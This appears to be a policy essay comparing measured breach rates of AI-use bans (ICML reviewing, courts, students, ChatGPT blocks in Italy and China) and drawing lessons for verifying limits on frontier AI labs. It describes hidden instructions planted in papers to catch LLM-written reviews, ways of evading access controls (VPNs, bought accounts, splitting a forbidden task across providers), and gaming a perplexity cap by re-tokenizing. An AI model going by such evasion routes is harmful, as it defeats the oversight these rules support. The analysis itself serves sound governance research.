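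The use of tools for getting around the block is better evidence of evasion. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used searches in other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched Google for VPNs if there had been no block. On the first working day of the block, searches were 52 points above that level on Google's relative scale, and the gap closed over the next few days. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, was about 10% higher that week, while use of Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed.

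These figures cover all internet users in Italy, and Google's scale doesn't measure how many people searched. The searches may include people who never installed a VPN, and they leave out those who didn't need to search because they already had one. Many companies also forbid VPNs on work computers, so evasion may have been easier at home. Developers who didn't get around the block could switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained available, so the block was much narrower than a ban on AI.

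Bonabi and colleagues argue that evasion barely affected their results, because the estimate was similar for the first week, when fewer people had had time to find a way around the ban. But search interest in VPNs was highest on the first working day, which weakens this argument.

### Papers from countries without access

Scientists in China, Russia and Iran could not legally get ChatGPT in its first years, because OpenAI required an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of its use in preprints, papers that scientists post online before journal publication. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. ChatGPT used words such as "delve" and "intricate" more often. The classifier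 labels each abstract, unlike a mixture estimate.

By August 2023, the detector flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with access to ChatGPT. False positives can't explain the gap, because the detector had flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts in both groups of countries before ChatGPT's release. Legal Chinese chatbots can't explain it either, because the first major one, Baidu's Ernie Bot, did not open to the general public until the end of that month. People in restricted countries could buy ready-made accounts and foreign phone numbers online. The 22% is closer to a breach rate than any figure from Italy, since OpenAI did not permit people to use ChatGPT in China, but the rule covered where people could use ChatGPT, not whether scientists could write with it.

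Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective. This follows only if scientists in countries with and without restrictions wanted ChatGPT equally, which is doubtful because a tool that polishes English is more useful to people who find it harder to write in English.

The block could have worked even if a larger share of scientists used ChatGPT in the country with the block than in the one without it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 scientists in one country would use ChatGPT if they could, and a block stops 150 of them, leaving 250 users. In another country, which has no block, 120 of 1,000 scientists use it.

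| | Without a block | With a block |
|---|---|---|
| Country with high demand | 40% (never observed) | 25% |
| Country with low demand | 12% | no block |

The block has cut ChatGPT use by more than a third, yet 25% of scientists in the blocked country still use it, compared with 12% in the country without a block. Someone who saw only these two percentages would conclude that the block had failed, or even that it had increased use. Comparing people with and without a ban at a conference or an employer can mislead in the same way.

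Bao and colleagues tried to estimate the missing 40% by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major rival, they found no significant difference between countries with and without access. Over the full period to March 2024, use was 2.2 points higher in the restricted countries. This comparison is fairer, but demand can differ for reasons other than language, and legal Chinese chatbots were available in the later months. Bao and colleagues also examined only abstracts, so they would have missed it if scientists with legal access used ChatGPT more for other work, such as coding.

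In programming, the pattern is reversed. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that American contributors published on GitHub, compared with 15.4% in Russia and 11.7% in China. Neither this gap nor the high figure for Chinese abstracts reliably shows whether the restrictions work, because use also differed widely between countries with access. In India, where ChatGPT was available, the share was 21.6%.

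## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table gives one headline figure for each case except ICML, which has three rows because investigators measured its ban in three ways. A "rate of use" includes AI use whether or not a rule forbade it.

| Case | Rule | Unit | Instrument | Result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 reviewers under the ban | Total ban | Reviews | Hidden instructions | 1.5% | Breach rate (minimum) |
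| The same | Total ban | Reviewers | Anonymous self-report | 22.5% | Breach rate |
| The same | Total ban | Reviews | Text detector | 47.8% | Breach rate |
| Reviewers for ten cancer journals, 2024 | Total ban | Reviewers' comments | Text detector | 4.8% | Breach rate |
| ICLR 2026 reviewers | Disclosure rule | Reviews | Text detector | 21% | Rate of use |
| Authors of NeurIPS 2026 position papers | Limited-use rule with disclosure | Papers | Text detector | 18.4% | Breach rate |
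| People filing US federal lawsuits, early 2026 | Varies by judge | Complaints | Text detector | 18% | Rate of use |
| Parties to court cases worldwide | Varies by court | Court cases | False citations | 2,334 | Count of traces |
| US federal judges | Judges set rules for their staff | Judges | Self-report | 61.6% | Rate of use |
| Office workers at companies that ban AI | Total ban | Employees | Self-report | 43% | Breach rate |
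| British GPs whose employer prohibits AI | Total ban | GPs | Self-report | 43% | Breach rate, if the use came after the ban |
| British undergraduates | Varies by university | Students | List experiment | 21.9% | Breach rate by students' own definition |
| Online workers told not to use AI, 2023 | Total ban | Summaries | Text detector | 24.0% | Breach rate |
| Scientists in China, 2023 | ChatGPT not offered there | Preprint abstracts | Text detector | 22% | Rate of use |

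ICML's ban was measured in three ways, and every breach rate in the table lies between the lowest and highest results. A difference between two cases therefore does not necessarily mean that the people in them behaved differently.

### Differences due to measurement

The largest differences come from how sensitive each method is. The hidden instructions and Pangram both measured the share of ICML reviews that broke the ban, but Pangram's figure is about 32 times as high because the hidden instructions catch only the most careless use.

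The rates also depend on what counts as a hit. ICML's 47.8% includes every review that Pangram did not class as human-written, whereas ICLR's 21% includes only those it classed as fully AI-generated. On ICML's definition, ICLR's figure would be over half.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) studies a programme that requires applicants to attest that they used no generative AI. It counts applicants with at least one essay that GPTZero labels "AI written" with high confidence. An applicant with three essays therefore has three chances to be counted. The count may miss an applicant who had AI write half of each essay, which the programme also forbids.

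Surveys also differ in the period they cover and in their wording. The two 43% figures in the table measure different things. One is the share of office workers who said they used AI regularly, and the other is the share of GPs, in a sample of only 35, who had ever used it. The students reported on the past 12 months and decided for themselves what counted as cheating.

The count of false citations has no denominator, so it can't give a rate. Charlotin, who compiles it, told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That may be true of false citations, but the count misses careful AI use, which doesn't produce them.

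### Which cases can be compared

The safest comparisons are between groups that researchers assigned at random and measured with the same instrument. ICML's reviewers meet both conditions, as do the online workers, only some of whom were told to avoid AI. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because people under a ban may hide their AI use better than people who aren't.

Figures from one source in different years are also comparable if the detector stays the same. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' reliance on AI, cites the rise in AI text in the federal complaints Shah and Levy studied as evidence that AI use in filings is "no longer anecdotal". This use of the figures is sound because the claim is about AI use rather than breaches.

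The ICML and ICLR figures can be compared only roughly. Pangram detected some AI text in 63.0% of reviews of ICML papers under the permissive rule and in over half of ICLR's reviews. Both are rates of AI use, but the version of the detector may have differed. The student surveys in Britain and Vietnam used nearly the same method and produced similar estimates, 21.9% and 23.7%, but the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points.

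Time alone could account for much of the gap between the cancer journals' 4.8% and ICML's 47.8%. Both are shares of reviews under a total ban, but the figures are two years apart. In Shah and Levy's sample, the flagged share rose from 3.5% in 2024 to 18% in early 2026. If AI use by cancer reviewers grew as fast, a detector would have flagged about 25% of their comments by then.

The 2,334 court cases and the 61.6% of judges who told Jaitley and colleagues that they use AI are not usefully comparable with any breach rate, because neither figure measures how often people broke a rule.

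### Differences that may be real

Some differences remain even when the measurement is the same. Evanko and Di Natale ran one detector over the abstracts that ten cancer journals received in 2024. It flagged 12% to 15% of abstracts at three of the journals and 28% to 33% at two others. False positives can't explain this difference, because the detector flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. These are rates of AI use rather than of violations, since authors could use AI if they disclosed it.

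One likely reason for such gaps is that some people benefit more from AI. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely to use it as other authors, presumably because they needed less help with the language. The experiment with online workers is stronger evidence, because the researchers made AI less convenient for randomly chosen workers, which reduced its use slightly more than forbidding it did.

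People can benefit from using AI even if it doesn't improve their results. Cohen-Sasson found no evidence that self-represented plaintiffs won more often after generative AI arrived, and courts were more likely to dismiss the complaints that looked AI-written. But AI may have helped some plaintiffs produce a complaint when they otherwise couldn't have.

Workload is a plausible cause at ICML, where submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026 and reviewers blamed the pressure. A test would compare reviewers who had few papers with reviewers who had many, but Kim and colleagues do not report that comparison.

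A rule's clarity probably affects compliance less than people who break it suggest. More ICML reviewers admitted to breaking the permissive rule than the ban. The permissive rule was harder to interpret, but reviewers under the ban also had more reason to hide their AI use. The Federal Court of Canada's disclosure rule was fairly clear, yet hardly anyone declared any AI use.

Some people may be unable to comply even with a clear rule. If a New York judge adopts the state's model rule, people representing themselves must review and certify AI-assisted filings, as lawyers must. *From Process to Evidence* found no research on whether self-represented people can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

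### The effect of choosing one's rule

Agarwal and colleagues stressed that the reviewers they penalised had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs. If people follow rules better when they have chosen them, offering a choice would be a simple way to improve compliance. At first glance, ICML's figures seem to support that premise. The table shows the share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written.

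| What the reviewer had asked for | Under the ban | Under the permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| The ban | 59.0% | No such reviewers |
| Either rule | 47.4% | 37.0% |
| The permissive rule | No such reviewers | 29.0% |

Among reviewers under the ban, those who had chosen it did 11.6 percentage points better than those who would have accepted either rule. The margin of error is about nine points, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

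Choosing the ban may have made reviewers feel more bound by it. But reviewers who chose it may also dislike LLMs and would use them less under any rule. Separating these explanations requires knowing how the same reviewers would behave under the permissive rule. If the act of choosing were the whole explanation, they would behave like reviewers with no preference, and about 37% of their reviews would be human-written. If dislike of LLMs were the whole explanation, and the ban affected everyone equally, the share would be about 49% (37.0 + 11.6). ICML never assigned a rule against a reviewer's stated preference, so nobody knows which figure is closer.

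The results in the permissive column slightly support the explanation based on reviewers' character. Reviewers who had asked for the permissive rule submitted a smaller share of human-written reviews than those with no preference, although choosing that rule did not commit them to using an LLM. But the gap is only eight percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so it may be due to chance.

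A future conference could separate the effect of choosing a ban from the traits of the reviewers who choose it. It could ask every reviewer for a preference, then draw lots to decide whose preferences to follow. Some reviewers who wanted the ban would get it because they had asked for it, and others because the organisers had assigned it to them regardless of their preference. The two groups should be equally fond of LLMs, so any difference in compliance would come from having chosen the ban.

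### Certainty and severity of punishment

ICML's main deterrent was a severe penalty, the rejection of a paper. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the evidence on crime, concludes that the chance of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

Punishment becomes much harsher when young offenders turn 18 and adult courts take over, but a careful study in Florida found no clear drop in offending at that age. Putting more police on the street, by contrast, consistently reduces crime. Severity still matters up to a point. In one randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue fines. Nagin argues that some unpleasant consequence is necessary, but that making an already harsh penalty harsher achieves little.

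NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research agency, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. It draws on an earlier essay by Nagin, so it is not independent support. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) emphasises perceived risk and reports that researchers consider deterrence a costly way to achieve minor gains in compliance.

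These findings may not fully apply to AI use at a desk. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being visible, and nobody watches reviewers as they work. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply but crimes like fraud changed less. Using a chatbot in private is more like fraud than robbery. Among the cases here, a supervised exam comes closest to visible policing.

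Nagin also points out that the certainty of punishment depends on a series of probabilities. At ICML, the hidden instructions caught an estimated 10% to 18% of the reviewers who broke the ban, and 79% of those caught lost a paper. A reviewer who broke the ban therefore had only about an 8% to 14% chance of losing a paper, mainly because detection was unlikely.

### Rare severe penalties and frequent mild ones

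Suppose that breaking a ban saves a reviewer eight hours of work. One conference catches 2% of those who break it and rejects a paper of theirs that took 500 hours to write. Another catches 50% and makes them do 20 hours of extra work. The expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the hours lost, is 10 hours at both conferences. A reviewer who calculates correctly would comply at either, because 10 hours is more than the eight saved.

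| | Rare and severe | Frequent and mild |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being caught | 2% | 50% |
| Penalty | 500 hours | 20 hours |
| Expected cost of a breach | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Expected cost if the reviewer thinks the chance is one point lower | 5 hours | 9.8 hours |
| Chance of never being caught in five breaches | 90% | 3% |

The severe penalty fails to deter people who even slightly underestimate the risk of being caught. A reviewer who thinks the chance is 1% instead of 2% expects to lose five hours and save eight, so they break the ban. The same error makes almost no difference at the other conference. When detection is rare, people also learn from experience to underestimate the risk, because nine in ten of those who break the ban five times are never penalized.

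ICML's own odds should have deterred reviewers who knew them. If a paper is worth 500 hours of work, an 8% to 14% chance of losing it is an expected loss of about 40 to 70 hours, probably far more than an LLM saves on five reviews. Many reviewers broke the ban anyway, perhaps because they had not heard of the test or knew that it could not detect the way they used an LLM.

Severe penalties also make every false accusation more harmful. If each conference in the example has 10,000 compliant reviewers and wrongly punishes 0.1% of them, its ten innocent reviewers lose a total of 5,000 hours of work at the severe conference and 200 at the mild one. The mild conference might need a less cautious detector to catch half of all breaches. But even if its false positive rate were ten times as high, its innocent reviewers would lose 2,000 hours, less than half the loss at the severe conference.

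ICML could justify a harsh penalty more easily than most organisers, because its test had almost no false positives. Organisers who rely on a text detector may hesitate to impose such a penalty even when they have good evidence, as university markers often do. That hesitation makes punishment even less certain.

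## What rules that cannot be enforced imply for governing more capable AI

An institution that finds its AI ban widely broken can keep the ban as a norm, enforce it harder, or allow AI use that people declare. It can also supply an approved tool that keeps logs, or judge the finished work and hold its author responsible. Each option needs its own checks. Governments and AI companies face the same difficulty in checking compliance when they try to restrict who uses powerful models or how capable those models become.

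### Keeping the ban or tightening it

Kim and colleagues asked people involved in ICML's reviewing whether they would prefer a different policy if reviewers did not fully comply. Of the 723 who answered in their own words, only 29 said they would. Some of them came to favour a total ban as the only clear line, arguing that any permitted use is a "slippery slope" towards having an LLM do the whole review. Others came to favour broad permission, arguing that limits nobody can enforce "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". This group is too small to show which view is more popular, but ICML's figures are relevant to both arguments.

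The slippery slope argument has some support, since a larger share of reviewers admitted to breaking the permissive rule than the ban. The complaint about honest reviewers has more support. By Pangram's count, the ban removed AI text from about 13 of every 100 reviews by randomly assigned reviewers and left it in four times as many. If LLMs save time, the reviewers who complied gave up that time while most of the others kept it.

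Even so, a weak ban is little trouble for an organiser, and most of the reviewers who had avoided LLMs cited the rule as a reason. Kim and colleagues recommend building norms, giving concrete examples of acceptable use and improving incentives rather than setting strict rules that nobody can enforce. Organisers would still need to know whether people were following the norm. An anonymous yearly survey could track this without accusing anyone, though it would understate breaches. Nobody has tested whether people keep following a norm once they learn how many others ignore it.

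If research on deterrence applies here, raising the chance of detection would deter more violations of the ban than raising the penalty. But hidden instructions work less well once reviewers know about them, and text detectors miss most AI polishing. Supervision, which works in an exam hall, would hardly work for 17,000 volunteers who review at home and can stop volunteering.

### Declarations, logs and responsibility for the work

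Kim and colleagues propose an "LLM usage form" so that reviewers feel free to declare more than polishing their prose. A reviewer might write, for example, that they used an LLM to help verify a theorem. A reviewer who may use an LLM for most things has less reason to lie than one under a ban, but the Federal Court of Canada received almost no declarations even after promising not to hold them against anyone. A compulsory form would at least stop people from forgetting to declare. Organisers could look for false answers by asking a random sample of reviewers, including those who declared nothing, for their chat records.

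Several respondents wanted the conference to provide its own LLM, log its use, and restrict it to approved tasks. This would protect confidential papers and give every reviewer the same tool, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it would not stop reviewers from using others. They also cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the ones their employer had approved.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 reviewers use an LLM. Of these, 450 use the conference's tool, and nine of them break the rule. The other 150 use private chatbots, and 100 of them break the rule. The breach rate in the conference's logs would be 2% (9/450), while the true rate among all reviewers would be 10.9% (109/1,000). The logs would miss most breaches because reviewers with something to hide use private chatbots.

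Many respondents preferred to hold reviewers responsible for the reviews they sign, regardless of how the reviews were produced. They suggested rejecting the papers of people who submit poor or plainly LLM-generated reviews, or banning them from reviewing and submitting for several years. This avoids having to determine who used AI, but somebody has to judge the reviews. If judging each of ICML's 90,822 main-track reviews took an area chair half an hour, the roughly 1,700 area chairs would need about 45,000 hours in total, or 26 hours each. Checking a random tenth would take each of them under three hours, which is feasible.

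Judging a review fairly is harder than finding the time to do it. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted in a paper. Missing a serious error is normal, so a conference could hardly punish reviewers for it. It could punish them for inventing references or criticizing things the paper does not contain, but a careful LLM user would remove those mistakes.

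Whether checking the finished work is enough depends on why the institution restricted AI. A court mainly needs accurate filings, so it can check the citations and mostly ignore how the lawyer wrote the brief. A law school wants its students to learn to reason, and a good essay does not show that they have. Checking the work is least useful for confidentiality rules, since a reviewer can upload a confidential manuscript to a public chatbot and still write an excellent review.

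### Four conditions that make a ban hard to check

Bans on AI in professional work are hard to check because people use AI in private, the tools are available everywhere, the output resembles a person's own work, and the user gains from using them. A rule on more capable AI should be easier to check when fewer of these conditions hold. This is an inference from the cases, and no study has tested it. The table compares only the first three conditions because users stand to gain from breaking any rule in it.

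| Rule | Is the act private? | Is the tool easy to get? | Does the result look innocent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers may not use LLMs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only approved people may use a model on its developer's servers | No, the developer can log it | Only through the developer or a stolen or borrowed account | Often |
| Nobody may use a downloadable model for a forbidden purpose | Yes | Yes, with suitable hardware | Often |
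| Officials must declare AI drafting | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| A laboratory may not use its newest model for research | From outsiders, yes, but not from the laboratory | Only inside the laboratory | Yes |
| Developers may not train models beyond a set capability | Partly, since training needs a large data centre | No | Yes, if the developer reports its own score |

### What a provider can control

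When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can record each request, limit how much an account uses, cut off anyone it suspects and withdraw the model. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Fable and Mythos models after the US government barred it from giving foreigners access, according to a *Fortune* report that Atkinson and O'Bryan cite. A government that wants to stop every reviewer or student from using chatbots has no single point of control.

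Access controls are better at checking accounts than the people who use them. When OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, people there could buy ready-made accounts and foreign phone numbers. A user's purpose is even harder to check, because a security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find a flaw in the same program. A user can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests and send them to different companies, so that no company has the full record.

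Openly released models remove even this partial record. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it on their own machines. The developer then has no logs and no way to revoke access. Large models still need powerful hardware. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher who tested open models in November 2026, had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on the machine. But companies can rent suitable computers, and outsiders cannot see what a user typed.

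In a policy statement, OpenAI predicts that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier and become broadly available. If so, a rule that depends on a provider's logs will stop working for a given level of capability once an open model reaches it. After that, enforcing a ban on use would be much like enforcing ICML's ban, except that the investigators might not know whom to investigate.

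### Looking for AI text in government documents

Governments' use of AI is hard to monitor because they control most of the records of it. American agencies must publish inventories of their AI use, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and audits have found the inventories incomplete or inaccurate. Atkinson and O'Bryan propose looking for AI-generated text in government publications, which outsiders can do without permission. Their model is the economist Armen Alchian, who used share prices in 1954 to infer that the hydrogen bomb's fuel contained lithium.

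The pilot study compared the average share of each document that Pangram flagged as AI-generated in 2021 with the share from 2024 to April 2026. Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant rise. China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, reached 13% in 2026 (95% confidence interval, 7% to 19%), and its science ministry reached 11% (2% to 21%). The highest figure in the United States was 10%, for *Military Review*, an Army journal. Pangram flagged no text in the White House science office's 2026 sample, which had only five documents.

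None of these figures is a breach rate, because Atkinson and O'Bryan did not check whether any rule forbade the use. The figures also do not show who used AI or for what purpose. *Military Review* publishes essays on doctrine and operations, so AI text there may reflect its contributors' writing habits rather than the Army's planning. A government could use AI heavily to choose targets or analyse intelligence and leave no AI text in any public document. Few independent tests have checked Pangram's accuracy in Chinese, and the company helped fund the study.

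The method could still test a disclosure rule. If an agency listed no use of AI for writing while a detector flagged a growing share of its reports, an auditor would have reason to question the agency. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest checking a fixed set of sources every month and treating changes as reasons to investigate, not as proof. They also want detectors that can identify which model wrote a text, which might reveal whether officials are using a foreign model despite export controls meant to deny them access. Officials who knew about such monitoring could paraphrase the text to avoid detection, as some students do.

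In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in the British and Swedish parliaments. They trained a classifier on written statements and motions from before 2021 and LLM versions of them, and found that AI text rose steadily in both parliaments from 2022. Politicians rarely disclose this use. International guidelines tell parliaments to label AI-assisted documents, but Suvanto and colleagues describe such guidance as mostly advice, so most of this use probably broke no binding rule.

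### A waiting period inside a laboratory

AI companies have begun to restrict their own use of AI because models that help build their successors could speed up development beyond human control. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

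Anthropic can probably check this rule far better than a conference can check its reviewers. Its staff would be using a model that nobody else has, on computers the company controls, so it could search its own logs. Even with perfect logs, the company would have to decide when a model counts as new and which tasks count as improving future models. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in shared software may be doing ordinary maintenance or AI research.

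Outsiders can't see the logs unless the company shows them. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR notes that Anthropic's report relies heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. Readers who can't see that evidence have to trust METR's judgement of it, which is still better than having only the company's word.

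### Limits on how capable a model may be

OpenAI proposed a much broader restriction the same day. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The post does not specify the first limit, who would check that laboratories comply, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

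The suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from data. For a test text of N fragments, with a probability p from the model for each fragment that actually came next, the calculation is

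loss = −(sum of log p over all fragments) / N

perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts OpenAI's loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. The later figure is close to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely fragments of text.

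OpenAI measures this on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training because a model that had memorised the test would score too well. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement. Anthropic tests its models on its own code too, so the two companies' scores are not comparable. Under such a scheme, the evidence of a laboratory's compliance would come from the laboratory itself. An inspector could fix this by running the test at every laboratory on the same secret text, provided each laboratory handed over the right model.

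*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's figures on 4 December and welcomed shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Laboratories can shift the loss figure, and a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

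The figures support the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149), according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

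*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. Across 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on an Epoch AI index. That is 52% (95% confidence interval, 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Progress under a cap could be faster than this estimate, because a company that could no longer improve pretraining would move its effort elsewhere. Ivanov adds that halving the speed may be worthwhile anyway.

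A developer can change a model's loss simply by changing how the model divides text. Suppose the log probabilities for a test file add up to −240. The loss is 0.80 if the model splits the file into 300 fragments and 0.96 if it splits it into 250 longer ones, although it predicts the file equally well either way. A rule that loss may not fall below 0.85 would prohibit only the first version. Calculating loss per character would close this loophole, but others are harder to close. Ivanov points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

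Pachocki did not propose to rely on loss alone, and Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A laboratory would find it harder to manipulate all of them at once. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

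Governments could instead limit the computing power that companies spend on improving AI, but companies would then have a reason to relabel that work as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, much as a total ban on AI use is easier to apply than a rule that allows polishing text. They propose a narrower definition so that companies can still spend computing power on safety. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit. A university can't treat doubtful cases of cheating the same way, because it would wrongly accuse students.

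### How far the comparison carries

ICML's reviewers belonged to a small profession, and nearly all of those under the ban had agreed to it, yet perhaps about half broke it. A company near the frontier of AI has far more to gain from breaking a rule than a reviewer who saves a few hours, and under the proposals so far it would measure its own compliance. This suggests that AI companies would keep an unverified promise to each other no more reliably than the reviewers kept theirs.

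The argument assumes that companies behave like individuals, which the evidence on usage bans does not test. A reviewer can break a ban alone, in a few minutes, with a browser. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, months of work and many employees, any of whom might report a breach. Only a few companies can do it, so inspectors could visit all of them. Randomised comparisons at ICML and among online workers also suggest that weak bans had some effect even on people who were almost impossible to monitor.

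Even if an unenforceable rule has some effect, that may not be enough. For a conference, 95% compliance among reviewers would be an excellent result. But if each of ten AI developers had an independent 95% chance of keeping to a limit, the chance that all ten did so would be only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). A breach or two would be tolerable if the limit were meant to slow development in general, but not if it were meant to prevent a dangerous capability from existing anywhere.

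The complaint that weak rules punish the honest also applies to companies. OpenAI states that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and argues that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. That would work only if competitors also followed the rules. A laboratory that suspects a rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too, whereas a reviewer loses little when another reviewer uses ChatGPT. Verification therefore matters more between companies, because it gives each one a reason to keep its own promise.

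Experience with usage bans is most relevant to rules on what individuals do with models, especially ones they can download, because all four conditions hold there. It is a much weaker guide to limits on development, which requires equipment that inspectors can find and count. But counting equipment does little to help enforce a limit on perplexity. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre from delivery records or a visit, but can't learn a model's loss without the laboratory's cooperation.
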